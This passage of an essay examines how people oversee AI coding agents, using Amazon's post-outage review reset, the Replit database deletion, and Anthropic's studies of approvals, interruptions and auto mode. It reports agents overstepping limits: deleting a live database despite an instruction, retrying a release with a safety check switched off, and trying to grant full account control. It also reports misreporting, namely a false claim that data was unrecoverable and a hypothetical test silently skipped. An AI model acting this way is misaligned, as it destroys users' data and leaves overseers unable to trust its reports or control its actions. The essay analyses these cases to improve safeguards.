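Reports conflict on what Amazon changed afterwards. NDTV, citing documents seen by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical retail systems, during which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the aim was to add "controlled friction" while the company worked on longer-term safeguards. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval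 for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. That denial is consistent with the reset if the two reviews applied to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI.

Outsiders can't tell whether the reference to AI was deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing. Either way, a company that counts only outages caused by AI-written code would record none for March, although an AI tool's advice led to one that month. It would learn more from a log of who or what proposed each change, who approved it and what carried it out.

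Managers had also given staff reasons to use the tools quickly. TechRadar reports a target for 80% of developers to use AI every week, and Roytburg notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Nothing published shows that either contributed to the outages, but a company with fewer engineers has less time to review changes twice.

### The Replit database

An earlier case shows why telling an agent what not to do is a weak safeguard. Replit sells an agent that builds applications from written requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out, wrote on X that it had deleted his application's live database, with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told it to change nothing more without his permission. The agent's output then wrongly indicated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried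 Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically keep the development database separate from the live one and add a mode for planning changes without making them. These remedies differ from Lemkin's instruction, which depended on the agent's compliance because the agent could still delete the data. Separating the databases is a form of envelopment, since an agent connected only to the development database can't delete the live one, however badly it misreads a request.

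### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting about 45 seconds.)

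People who let an agent run have more reason to interrupt it than people who approve each step, who can stop it at the next prompt. If Tom stops reading harmless requests to open files and instead watches what the agent is doing to the checkout page, he approves fewer actions and may supervise better. Anthropic concludes that oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and does not require approving every action.

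That is a reasonable principle, but the interruption figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from people who already had what they needed. The extra interruptions may therefore reflect impatience as well as vigilance. Experienced users are also those who kept using the product, so some of the difference may come from who stayed rather than what they learned. The data also can't show whether an interruption came before or after the damage.

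Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent is working better. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But the number of interventions alone doesn't show whether an agent needs less correction or its user has stopped checking its work.

Letting an agent run reduces oversight when nobody is watching, or when the agent can do something irreversible before a watcher could react. Interrupting the agent would not have helped Lemkin once it had deleted his database. People are also less involved in complex tasks, where there is more to follow. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex.

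### A test with planted commands

Approving each action individually can also be poor oversight. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Planted errors of this kind would show how well reviewers at the Danish agency were checking. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands. The table is calculated from the published totals.

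| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers got worse during a session, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

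The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no stake in the code, so engineers protecting their own company's systems might well be more careful. Anthropic also makes the product that did better. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to explain by indifference alone, because the testers cared just as little at the start. People seem to learn to approve the next prompt after a long run of harmless ones, much as the accountants learned not to open reports after years of correct ones.

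A check also has to let harmless actions through. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the job. But auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That sample is small, and Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review of high-stakes systems.

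Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often each kind was flagged.

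### Why agents' errors are hard to see

Many of the errors in Anthropic's internal log looked like ordinary problem-solving, which makes them harder to spot than an openly dangerous command. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (alternative versions of the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another asked it to cancel a job, and it picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In a third case, a safety check stopped a new version from going live, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Each action served the request in some way, so to catch the error, a reviewer has to know what the user meant and who else depends on the system.

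The agent's own report is often the easiest to review, but it can be wrong, as Lemkin found when his agent wrongly told him the data couldn't be restored. A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose Tom's agent can't find the test for expired discount codes, skips it, and reports only the tests that passed. Tom then has no reason to ask about the missing one. A separate program that lists which tests ran would be a better source.

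Asking the agent to check its own work also has limits. Language models tend to rate their own output too favourably, so an agent might approve its own faulty repair or prefer it to someone else's better one, which is a good reason to use a different reviewer.

The volume of work adds to the difficulty, as an agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn on average in the sessions Anthropic analysed. Subject knowledge helps people recover when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those led by novices. If agents do most of the routine work, companies will need to keep their experts in practice.

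### What each safeguard costs

Limited permissions are the most dependable protection because they work even when nobody notices the mistake. Tom's agent needs to edit the discount code but not to delete the customer database. At Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to arrange read-only access to billing information, and it tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but an agent without permission to grant that role would have failed even without the block.

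The drawback is that agents get stuck when a task needs more access than anyone expected. Somebody then has to decide what to allow, and a busy engineer may grant everything to avoid being asked again. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. Separate identities for agents could help by letting a company give an agent fewer rights than the engineer who uses it. AWS previewed these identities in December 2026, a year after the Cost Explorer outage, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026).

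If each of Amazon's 335 critical systems had one change a day, and each change needed two 20-minute reviews, reviewing would occupy about 28 engineers full-time, so it matters where a company uses human review. Reviewing plans may be a better use of engineers' attention than approving commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests. Users probably made many of those rejections because they changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake, but the rejections show that people read the plans. Plans are also short, and users see them before the agent has done anything. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, which tested people clicking through a stream of prompts, not an engineer with half an hour to examine one important change.

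Releasing a change to a few customers first, as F-Secure sometimes did with new rules, would have suited the March incident, in which Amazon said an error had spread too far. But it slows urgent repairs, and it can't limit the harm from a single action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting a database that customers share.

Being able to reverse a change helps with errors that every other safeguard misses. This is easy for code, because engineers keep every earlier version, and harder for data, because restoring last night's copy can lose today's orders. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company's own model classified the actions without being able to see what happened afterwards. Even a reversible action can cause a long outage. Kiro's plan was to delete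 and recreate the environment, and the service was reportedly down for 13 hours. Companies need to practise restoring their systems to find out how long it takes.

Amazon has continued to give agents more freedom, though not always where they could cause an outage. Goldberg (2026) says in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. A bug in the program could make a developer's tests misleading but would not delete anything on Amazon's servers.
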